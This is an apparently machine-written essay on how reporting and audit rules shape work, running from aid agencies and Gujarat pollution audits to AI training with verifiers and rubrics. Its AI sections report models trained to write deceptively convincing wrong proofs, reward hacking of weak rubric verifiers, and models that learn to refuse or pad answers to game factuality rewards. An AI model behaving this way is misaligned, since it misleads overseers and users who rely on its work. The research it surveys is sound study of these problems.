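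The penalties were just as uneven. USAID could expect stiff ones if it broke a reporting rule, but none if its staff stopped talking to local officials about reform. Health programmes grew from about 6% of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. In 2009, programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8%, or 4% excluding Afghanistan and Iraq.

These budget figures fit the argument but don't establish it. Natsios says health spending also grew because no lobby in the donor countries opposes saving children's lives. The United States also launched a very large HIV/AIDS programme during those years. Natsios is not a neutral judge of the auditors either, since he used to head the agency they audited.

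The principle is also too broad. Natsios describes an American-backed effort to build a network of health clinics in Afghanistan, whose planners said it would take six or seven years to show measurable results. From the end of Taliban rule in 2001 to 2008, deaths among children under five fell by 26%. If the clinics caused much of this decline, then building institutions did produce a measurable result, and the problem was that overseers wanted numbers too soon. Vaccinating a million children may also be more useful than advising a ministry that ignores the advice, even if only the advice could in principle transform the country.

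### When tight control costs most

Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, tested a more careful version of the claim. An agency that fears its legislature or board needs figures to show that it is succeeding, so its managers set targets for field staff. These targets can stop staff from wasting money or pursuing their own plans, but they also stop staff from acting on things they know and can't prove. For example, staff may know that a minister is about to lose power and that the project needs other allies. Honig expected this restriction to do the most harm in unstable countries, where plans go out of date quickly.

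The data covered more than 9,000 projects by nine aid agencies in 140 countries. Each project had an overall success score from 1 to 6. Honig scored each agency's autonomy and used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was.

All the agencies did worse in less predictable countries, but the least autonomous agencies' scores fell much more. The model predicts that the least autonomous agency's average score would be more than half a point lower in a fragile country, such as Nigeria, than in a fairly stable one, such as Armenia. For the most autonomous agency, the predicted drop is about 0.06 points.

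Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2014), an earlier version of the work, also compared types of project. In fragile states, autonomy helped mainly in projects whose results are hard to measure, such as training a ministry's staff. It didn't have the same advantage in projects such as road building, where an overseer can see whether the road exists. Honig's case studies suggested that autonomy might even do harm when the country was very predictable and the task very easy to measure. This roughly fits the multitask theory, in which a target does little damage if it covers most of what the principal wants.

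The statistical evidence has serious gaps. Agencies often rated their own projects, and a 4 from one agency may not mean the same as a 4 from another. Honig therefore compared each agency only with itself. This shows which agencies' results worsen more in difficult countries, but not which agency does better in any one country. The main autonomy score combines indicators such as how predictable an agency's funding was and whether it used the recipient government's own purchasing systems. It doesn't count reports or targets directly, but it agreed fairly well with a small survey of aid experts. With only nine agencies, some other difference between them could explain the result. The nine did not include USAID or any of the ten least autonomous agencies on Honig's wider list.

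Honig compared USAID with its British counterpart, the Department for International Development (DFID), through interviews. In the mid-2000s, both agencies tried to help South African towns manage their money and services. USAID ran training sessions and counted the people who came. DFID placed advisers in town governments for two or three years and let them set many of their own goals.

USAID had considered placing advisers too, but at first decided against it, partly because their work would have been hard to measure consistently. That decision is unusually direct evidence of substitution. The head of the project in its later years said they chose indicators "because it was easier to count". The attendance records were accurate, so an audit of them would have found nothing wrong, but people who worked on the project told Honig that the training achieved very little.

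DFID's project was not a great success, but both its staff and the people it helped described some lasting improvements in how towns were run. USAID eventually sent advisers as well. The comparison covers only one pair of projects and relies mainly on the memories of people involved, and the agencies differed in more than their reporting rules. The interviews add to the statistics by describing how a reporting requirement changed the work itself.

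### Audits that reduced corruption

Legislators who demand reports from an aid agency are usually worried about waste and theft, and audits can reduce both. Gerardino and colleagues cite research by Avis, Ferraz and Finan in which government audits reduced corruption in Brazil. Benjamin Olken found that a higher risk of an audit curbed corruption in road building in Indonesia, and Zamboni and Litschig found the same for public purchasing in Brazil. (Stephan Litschig is also one of the authors of the Chilean study.)

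These findings are compatible with the Chilean ones, because the Chilean study measured how officials bought things, not whether they stole. The same audits might have reduced both theft and the use of auctions. Chile also had relatively little corruption to remove, ranking 20th least corrupt of 176 countries in 2012. But Zamboni and Litschig found less corruption in more open purchasing procedures, so an audit that drives officials away from auctions could undo some of its benefit.

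*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives the clearest account of how to make an audit work. It reports an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Some audits cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggests that the auditors had invented some of the readings.

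Gujarat already had strict rules for auditors on paper. They could lose their licence for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them, so auditors gained nothing by reporting honestly and risked losing clients.

The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a new system. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund, enough to cover the real cost of the work. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for readings closer to the engineers'.

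In 29% of audits under the old system, the auditor falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories in the new one, so the change came mainly from their incentives rather than from the regulator finding more honest people.

The factories also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. The dirtiest factories cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

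These audits differed from the Chilean ones in two ways. First, the auditors measured pollution itself, so a factory couldn't improve its result by switching to a procedure with fewer steps to check. It could still have stopped polluting at only the places where auditors took readings, and the repeat visits would have missed this because the engineers took readings at the same places. Second, the regulator in Gujarat paid auditors for accuracy, so they gained nothing by reporting more or fewer faults than there were. Chile's comptroller, by contrast, had designed its checklist to find infractions.

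Duflo and colleagues list Olken's study of Indonesian roads among the studies that measure corruption by comparing what people report with an independent estimate. Under such a test, neater paperwork alone wouldn't count as an improvement.

Publishing the results probably doesn't explain why Brazil's and Chile's audits had different effects. Brazil released its audit findings to voters, and other research found that voters used them in elections, but Chile also puts its final audit reports online.

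Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so their experiment can't show which change mattered most. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but that comparison wasn't randomized. A government that copied only the cheapest part, such as assigning auditors at random, might not get the same result.

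## Training AI models to write answers a verifier can check

Gujarat's regulator paid auditors more when their readings matched an independent check. AI developers can do something similar on a much larger scale by scoring a model on thousands of problems whose answers they already know. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Developers can also train the verifier along with the model.

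In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first rewarded a model only for correct final answers to grade-school word problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models. They did worst on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

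### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues then made legibility part of the reward. They adapted an earlier game in which a prover writes a solution and a verifier estimates whether it is correct. Their prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family. The main verifier, a smaller model whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power, stood in for a person who knows less than the prover.

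In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problems. They can label the solutions because they have the answers.

The prover then works on a separate set of problems. Its instructions randomly assign it a helpful role, in which it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, or a deceptive role, in which the convincing solution should be incorrect. The reward depends on how convincing the verifier rates a solution compared with the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role.

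| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, more convincing than average | Plus the margin above average | Minus the margin |
| Incorrect, more convincing than average | Minus the margin above average | Plus the margin |
| No more convincing than average | −1 | −1 |

A round can end when the verifier scores the deceptive solutions as highly as the helpful ones. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, then restart both models from their original state. The next verifier is trained on the earlier deceptive solutions, so the deceptive prover has to find new ways to mislead it.

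In the first round, a deceptive solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambled about the seller's relatives. By the third round, a deceptive solution to a problem about buying paint was clear throughout but divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it had the buyers pay for four gallons instead of three.

The bottom row of the table nearly penalizes unclear work, because a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier gets −1, just like an unconvincing wrong one. The researchers also tried a milder rule, under which a helpful prover always got more for a correct solution than for an incorrect one, but training went worse. The two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could probably recognize the deceptive prover without checking the mathematics. But the researchers may not have chosen the best settings for the milder rule, and they didn't show its solutions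 to human judges.

### The legibility tax

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. By the last round, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The prover was also more accurate than the original model, but it had gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their final accuracies at 60% for the prover and 80% for the correctness-only model.

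That gap of about 20 percentage points is the *legibility tax*, the performance a model loses when developers train it to give answers a verifier can check.

Whether legibility is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how well the user can check solutions. Suppose a user acts only on solutions that seem right, and misjudges 10% of the legible model's solutions and 20% of the more accurate model's. Of 100 answers from the legible model, the user accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 4 of the 40 wrong ones. Of 100 from the more accurate model, the user accepts 64 of the 80 right ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. The user acts on the same number of wrong answers from each model, but gets fewer right answers from the legible one. If the user's error rate stays twice as high for the more accurate model, the legible model provides more right answers only when the user misjudges more than 20% of its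 solutions.

Legibility matters more if the model might be trying to deceive the user. In an earlier pilot, people found deceptive solutions harder to spot in later rounds, which suggests that people tend to miss the same flaws that a small model misses. But only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable. Asked for the age of a girl's father, one prover wrote at length about "useful naming conventions" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. This is an extreme case of a performative record, written for a verifier too weak to distinguish reasoning from padding. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poor settings may have contributed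 to both failures.

The researchers also think they may have overstated how much accuracy the prover loses when it is trained to write checkable answers. The prover used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so training that made the text easier to read may have interfered with solving the problem. They suggest having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution.

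### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tested this idea in February 2026. They trained a *solver* only to get the right answer, then stopped changing it. A second model, the *translator*, rewrote the solver's work in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer or explained a wrong answer convincingly. A deceptive translator, which knew the right answer, tried to make the verifier accept a wrong one.

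They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. In the ordinary game, by contrast, final accuracy was almost 35 points below the solver's.

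That second gap is weaker evidence about the original tax. Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI had, and different instructions and training methods. They stopped the ordinary game in its fourth round because the deceptive prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They also point out that the ordinary prover had to write its proof without first reasoning in a separate draft. This could explain much of the tax even if one model can learn to be both correct and clear.

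The helpful prover in the original experiment became less accurate towards the end of each round, possibly for another reason. It was the same model as the deceptive prover, with different instructions, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning to deceive interfered with learning to help.

Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, so it is also unclear how legible they were. They say the translations became shorter and better structured, and give an example about a library that lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the translator correctly stated that the library lent 42 books and then 126, for a total of 168, but left out the addition. The deceptive translator wrote nearly the same steps and stopped at 126. A reader can easily supply the missing sum here, but in a harder problem the missing step might be the one that needs checking.

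These results count against the claim that making answers easier to check always makes them less useful. A nurse who writes a longer note has less time for the patient, but a developer can have a second model write the explanation while the first only produces the answer. Running the second model costs money, but the answers don't have to get worse.

### Why school mathematics is a favourable test

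Both experiments relied on a known answer to every training problem. A developer who wants a model to give good advice on a business plan has no such answers, so they couldn't be sure which convincing explanations to reward.

Mathematical reasoning is also easy to put into words. Kirchner and colleagues contrast it with recognizing a face, which people do easily but struggle to justify. A paediatrician who sees at a glance that a baby is ill has the same difficulty.

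Using a second model as a translator is also safer in mathematics, because a proof can be valid even if the solver reached its answer another way. When a model recommends a medical treatment, a second model's explanation may leave out the real reason for the recommendation. The second model would then resemble O'Neill's experts, who make up reasons the public will accept.

The prover had to answer whatever problem it received and couldn't choose an easier one. The legibility tax therefore measures worse performance on the same task rather than a switch to an easier one.

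### Penalizing the verifier for indecision

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a verifier for AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A *judge* model looks at the agent's latest screenshots and lists what must be true if the task is complete. If it can't tell whether the task is complete, it can send a second model, the *probe*, to look through the computer for evidence. The verifier itself receives the lowest reward when it leaves the verdict unresolved.

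| Judge's verdict | Reward without a probe | Reward with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing the verifier makes sense when the work is checkable but the verifier checks it badly. In one example, the agent had to put speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. An untrained judge asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge asked the probe to look for a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to show that the agent had failed.

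The reward could also encourage the judge to guess when it is unsure. A coin-toss guess after a probe earns 0.2 on average, while admitting uncertainty earns −1, so the judge never gains by saying it is unsure. However, guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement. During a new agent's training, the trained judge left 0.4% of verdicts unresolved, compared with 1.9% for the untrained one. Its agreement with an independent test of the task rose from 77.8% to 81.4%. Even if it had guessed correctly in all the extra cases it resolved, that would account for less than half of the rise.

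The agent earns 1 if the judge's verdict is success and 0 otherwise, so an unclear verdict counts as a failure. In the earlier worked example, giving no credit was milder than imposing a penalty. Here rewards of 0 and 1 have the same effect as −1 and 1, because the training method compares several attempts at the same task and rescales their rewards. The effect of an unclear verdict depends on whether it ranks with failure, with success or somewhere between them.

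Wang and colleagues didn't compare these options for the agent. Out of 280 tasks, the number the agent could solve at least once in four attempts rose from 123 to 132 with the trained judge and to 128 with the untrained one. So few verdicts were unresolved that we can learn almost nothing from these figures about how penalizing unresolved verdicts affects an agent.

*SmartSnap* (2025) makes the agent more responsible for proving its work. An agent that operates a phone learns to collect a few pieces of decisive evidence as it goes, which makes its work easier to check and also raises its success rate. Checkability and usefulness improved together, much as in the version of the worked example where a good note takes only a few minutes.

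### Claims that a checker can't settle

Attempts to stop models from making things up come closer to testing this problem directly. One scoring method, VeriScore, splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and bases the score on how many claims the evidence supports. According to *BLEUBERI* (2025), VeriScore's guidelines count a claim as unsupported if the evidence is inconclusive or contradicts it. A model can therefore lose reward for adding a true but obscure detail.

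In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model. They rewarded one copy according to the share of its claims that were supported. The other received full reward for an answer unless the checker found a contradiction, in which case it received none.

| | Original model | Rewarded for supported claims | Rewarded for no contradictions |
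|---|---|---|---|
| Claims judged incorrect in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Score for general helpfulness (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

An AI judge scored helpfulness by comparing answers to everyday requests. The model rewarded for supported claims learned to write vague, "trivially true statements" instead of informative details. This looks very much like substitution within an answer, where claims that are easy to support replace ones that would help the user.

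The two rules treated unclear claims differently, but one also scored claims separately while the other judged the whole answer. Chen and colleagues also tried scoring claims separately while giving full credit to any claim the checker couldn't contradict. Helpfulness still fell, because the model added correct statements that had little to do with the question. The penalty for unclear claims may have contributed to the original drop, but this result suggests that scoring claims separately can reduce helpfulness even without that penalty.

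The experiments didn't include a scoring rule that leaves unclear claims out of the count. Suppose an answer contains six supported claims, one contradicted claim and three unclear ones. It scores 60% if unclear claims count as failures, 90% if they earn full credit and about 86% if they are left out. Adding another unclear claim lowers the first score, raises the second and leaves the third unchanged, so only the third rule gives the model no reason to add or remove unclear claims.

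Generous rules have their own problems. With weaker limits on how far training could change the model, the no-contradictions rule produced short, uninformative answers that gave the checker little to contradict. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, saw a similar problem with KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Under that rule, a model scores higher on average by declining unless it is more than two-thirds sure. In several of their training runs, the model ended up refusing to answer. It could earn reward this way without doing anything useful, as it could with vague filler in the worked example.

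Amatya and colleagues also give a reason for caution about this line of research. They retrained a base model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy, and overall none did significantly better than the base model. One method, from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewards detail and relevance as well as the share of supported claims, but 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with it contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. However, the reproduction used only about a tenth of the original amount of training, and the five methods didn't include the no-contradictions rule.

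### Answers cut off before the end

Developers limit how much a model can write during training. An answer that reaches the limit stops before giving a result, so the verifier can't tell whether the reasoning would have succeeded. Developers often score these answers as failures, but they can also leave them out of training. Research on mathematical reasoning compares these two approaches.

Penalizing answers that are cut off at the length limit can punish sound reasoning just for being long. *DAPO* (2025) found that leaving these answers out made training more stable and improved accuracy on competition problems. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports a related problem from early in training, when the model's overall accuracy rose because it finished more answers within the limit. Its accuracy on the answers it finished fell sharply over the same period and only later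 began to recover. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the decline.

*rStar2-Agent* (2025) found no benefit from ignoring unfinished answers during training, and these answers became more common. Many contained repetitive text, so the developers kept the penalty for unfinished answers.

The length limit may explain the disagreement. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), ignoring unfinished answers helped when the limit was about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but penalizing them worked better at about 32,000. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, also found clear benefits from ignoring them at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 the model tended to write longer answers. This is probably because a tight limit cuts off a lot of sound reasoning, while the answers that exceed a generous limit are mostly rambling. If so, penalizing answers that get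 unclear verdicts works best when most of those answers are bad.

These experiments measured accuracy, so they test whether the penalty improved or worsened the work. But a model can often avoid an unfinished answer by writing less, while the nurse at the bedside has no similarly easy way to make the conversation checkable. The experiments also gave no credit for unfinished answers.

A penalty for proven misconduct seems to do less harm. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalized agents for actions that a program could identify as violations, such as destructive computer commands. When the agents got no reward for completing the task, they learned to do nothing, like the agent in the worked example that declines work when the penalty is too high. When Li and Shi combined the penalty with a reward for success, harmful actions on one set of tasks fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, with no clear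 change in the success rate. They advise against penalizing steps merely for making no progress, because an agent can avoid that penalty by taking no steps.

When a model fails to prove a logical statement during training, *VeriLogic* (2026) gives it no credit for a proof but doesn't treat the failure as evidence that the statement is false.

No published experiment seems to have compared penalizing, ignoring and crediting unclear verdicts on the same work and also measured how useful the work was. Such an experiment would need tasks whose value the researchers know but the verifier can't always establish. It would also have to let the agent choose among tasks, because otherwise the agent couldn't substitute checkable work for useful work.

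## AI models scored by rubrics and automated tests

Unlike the mathematics problems in the last section, a question such as what to do about a baby's fever has no answer key. For such questions, developers often write a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted, and have a second AI model score each answer against it. For software, they use test suites, which check how a program behaves but not whether other programmers could maintain it.

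### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

A rubric reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

R = Σ wₖgₖ ÷ Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. For criteria that describe faults, gₖ is 1 when the answer avoids the fault.

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever. A doctor should see a baby that young the same day, because the fever can mean a serious infection. A short answer includes both the advice and the reason. A much longer answer also explains the risk but suggests watching the baby overnight first.

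| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen today | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why fever is more serious at this age | 3 | Met | Met |
| Lists other warning signs | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Gives advice on feeding and fluids | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Warns against aspirin | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Uses clear headings | 1 | Not met | Met |
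| Score | 12 | 7 (58%) | 8 (67%) |

The long answer scores higher even though it gives dangerous advice, so a model trained on this reward would learn to write more answers like it. If the rubric had another criterion against delaying urgent care, with a weight of 4, the short answer would score higher, with 11 out of 16 (69%) against 8 (50%) for the long one. But the rubric's writer would have to anticipate that fault, and it is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can mislead.

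### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using a verifier model to score its answers against rubrics. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but only for comparison. On the model's answers before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

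Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the model's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Two larger models trained with the weak verifier on the medical questions followed much the same pattern as the small one.

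The weak verifier's mistakes eventually lowered the quality of the answers. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and it wasn't used for training. The model's score on it rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, while the scores GPT-4o-mini gave the model kept rising. The model still finished better on HealthBench than it started, but with the strong verifier it reached 31.6%.

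The verifier wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had another model delete everything that met it, leaving the generic remarks. As the verifier, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier gives it credit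 for asking.

Some of the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to the strong verifier may be the panel's, because GPT-OSS-120B matched medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did on a separate set of answers the experts had graded.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A stronger verifier reads answers more accurately, so it wrongly marks fewer criteria as met. It can't make up for missing criteria, because it only applies the ones in the rubric. In the fever example, a perfect verifier would still give the long answer 67%.

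Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model they had trained with the strong verifier. The three panel models compared its answers to 500 questions with the original model's answers, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. In the comparison without the rubric, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

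| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% to criteria for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of the "containing" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

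The judges without a rubric were meant to give a *holistic judgment*, an overall assessment not restricted to a fixed list of criteria. But their instructions told them to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those rules are sensible, but they favoured the original model. No doctors compared the two sets of answers, and the researchers ran each training setup only once. On HealthBench's questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

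The stronger verifier reduced the damage. According to one of the judges, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and by 0.31 with the strong one. False credits therefore seem to have caused much of the harm, particularly in science, and gaps in the rubrics could explain the rest.

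### Dropping criteria at random

Rubrics used for training can require details that a useful answer doesn't need. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A useful answer fits on one line: mostly between one and four, and most often at two or three. One of the rubric's 16 criteria is that the answer be brief, but others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors.

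A verifier can easily check for features such as headings and lists, and a model that learns to add them can earn points on thousands of questions. Yang and colleagues therefore ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single shortcut earned points every time. They scored all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair.

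GPT-4o-mini was again the verifier during training, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regularly graded answers to new questions. When the largest model trained on full medical rubrics, its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, even as its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Dropping criteria softened the decline. These are the stronger judge's average scores for that model late in training:

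| | Full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

The method takes one line of code and no extra calls to the verifier. Dropping similar criteria together raised scores by another 1 to 3 points, but it requires sorting the criteria by similarity first. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

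Dropping criteria from the rubric hardly changed the best score reached during training. In medicine, that score was 31.2% with the full rubric and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would therefore do about as well with the full rubric, but couldn't identify that moment from GPT-4o-mini's rising scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to detect, with few resources, when training has stopped teaching a model what a rubric asks for. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This point comes when that likelihood stops rising. In their main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, neither stopping early nor dropping criteria can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

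### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points, because a model can then make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. Before training anything, the researchers tested for this incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

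The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, the two criteria about urgency might form one group and the other four a second. The short answer would still score 7 out of 12, but the long one would fall from 8 to 5 because it would get no points for explaining the danger without telling the parent to act. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care.

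The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with several versions of the reward and tested it on HealthBench. *Coverage* is its score on the detailed criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is its score on criteria that doctors agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
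|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score based on the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Ordinary rubric training cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered slightly more. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on added points wrote a 10,900-character reply that failed both of the doctors' criteria. The ProRubric model's 5,300-character reply met both.

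Having the verifier read the whole list and give one overall score was a simpler change that worked just as well. The single score led to better answers here than scoring the criteria separately and adding up the points, although Wang and Huang argued that a single number can cover only one dimension of quality.

ProRubric takes more work than dropping criteria, because a model has to sort and rewrite the criteria once for each training question. The researchers didn't measure the resources needed to run the verifier. ProRubric also did slightly worse than ordinary rubric training on a set of research questions that call for broad coverage (61.1 against 62.9). And it made the model's answers far less appropriate than before training, probably because points still add up across groups. The two remedies' gains aren't directly comparable, since the researchers used different tests and judges.

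Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. On writing tasks, two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the model given ordinary rubric training to the original in almost every pair. On science questions, one of these judges preferred the original model in 90% of pairs and the other in only 1%. This disagreement suggests that an AI model's overall judgment can be a poor standard too, at least when nobody has checked it against experts.

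### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which an AI model receives a real problem report from an open-source software project and writes a change to the code. Automated tests check whether the change works. In the project itself, a *maintainer*, someone who looks after the code, would read the change and decide whether to merge it into the project.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that maintainers would merge only about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing which changes came from AI. The five models that wrote them dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

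That estimate includes a correction for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, its corrected score is 50%. Maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores after this correction, compared with 35 points before it.

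Some correction is clearly needed, because a maintainer who rejects a third of acceptable work will reject some good AI work too. But with only 47 human changes, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the model in the example between 43% and 63%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes from their own projects, which would make the AI models look worse by comparison, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI models.

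Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The tests should have caught the first two, but they mostly didn't check code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality.

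METR explicitly doesn't claim these results show a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the problems.

An earlier study, METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, found an even wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff examined 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked adequate documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed. The original programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task, so these drafts might still have saved time.

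### Scoring what a maintainer would accept

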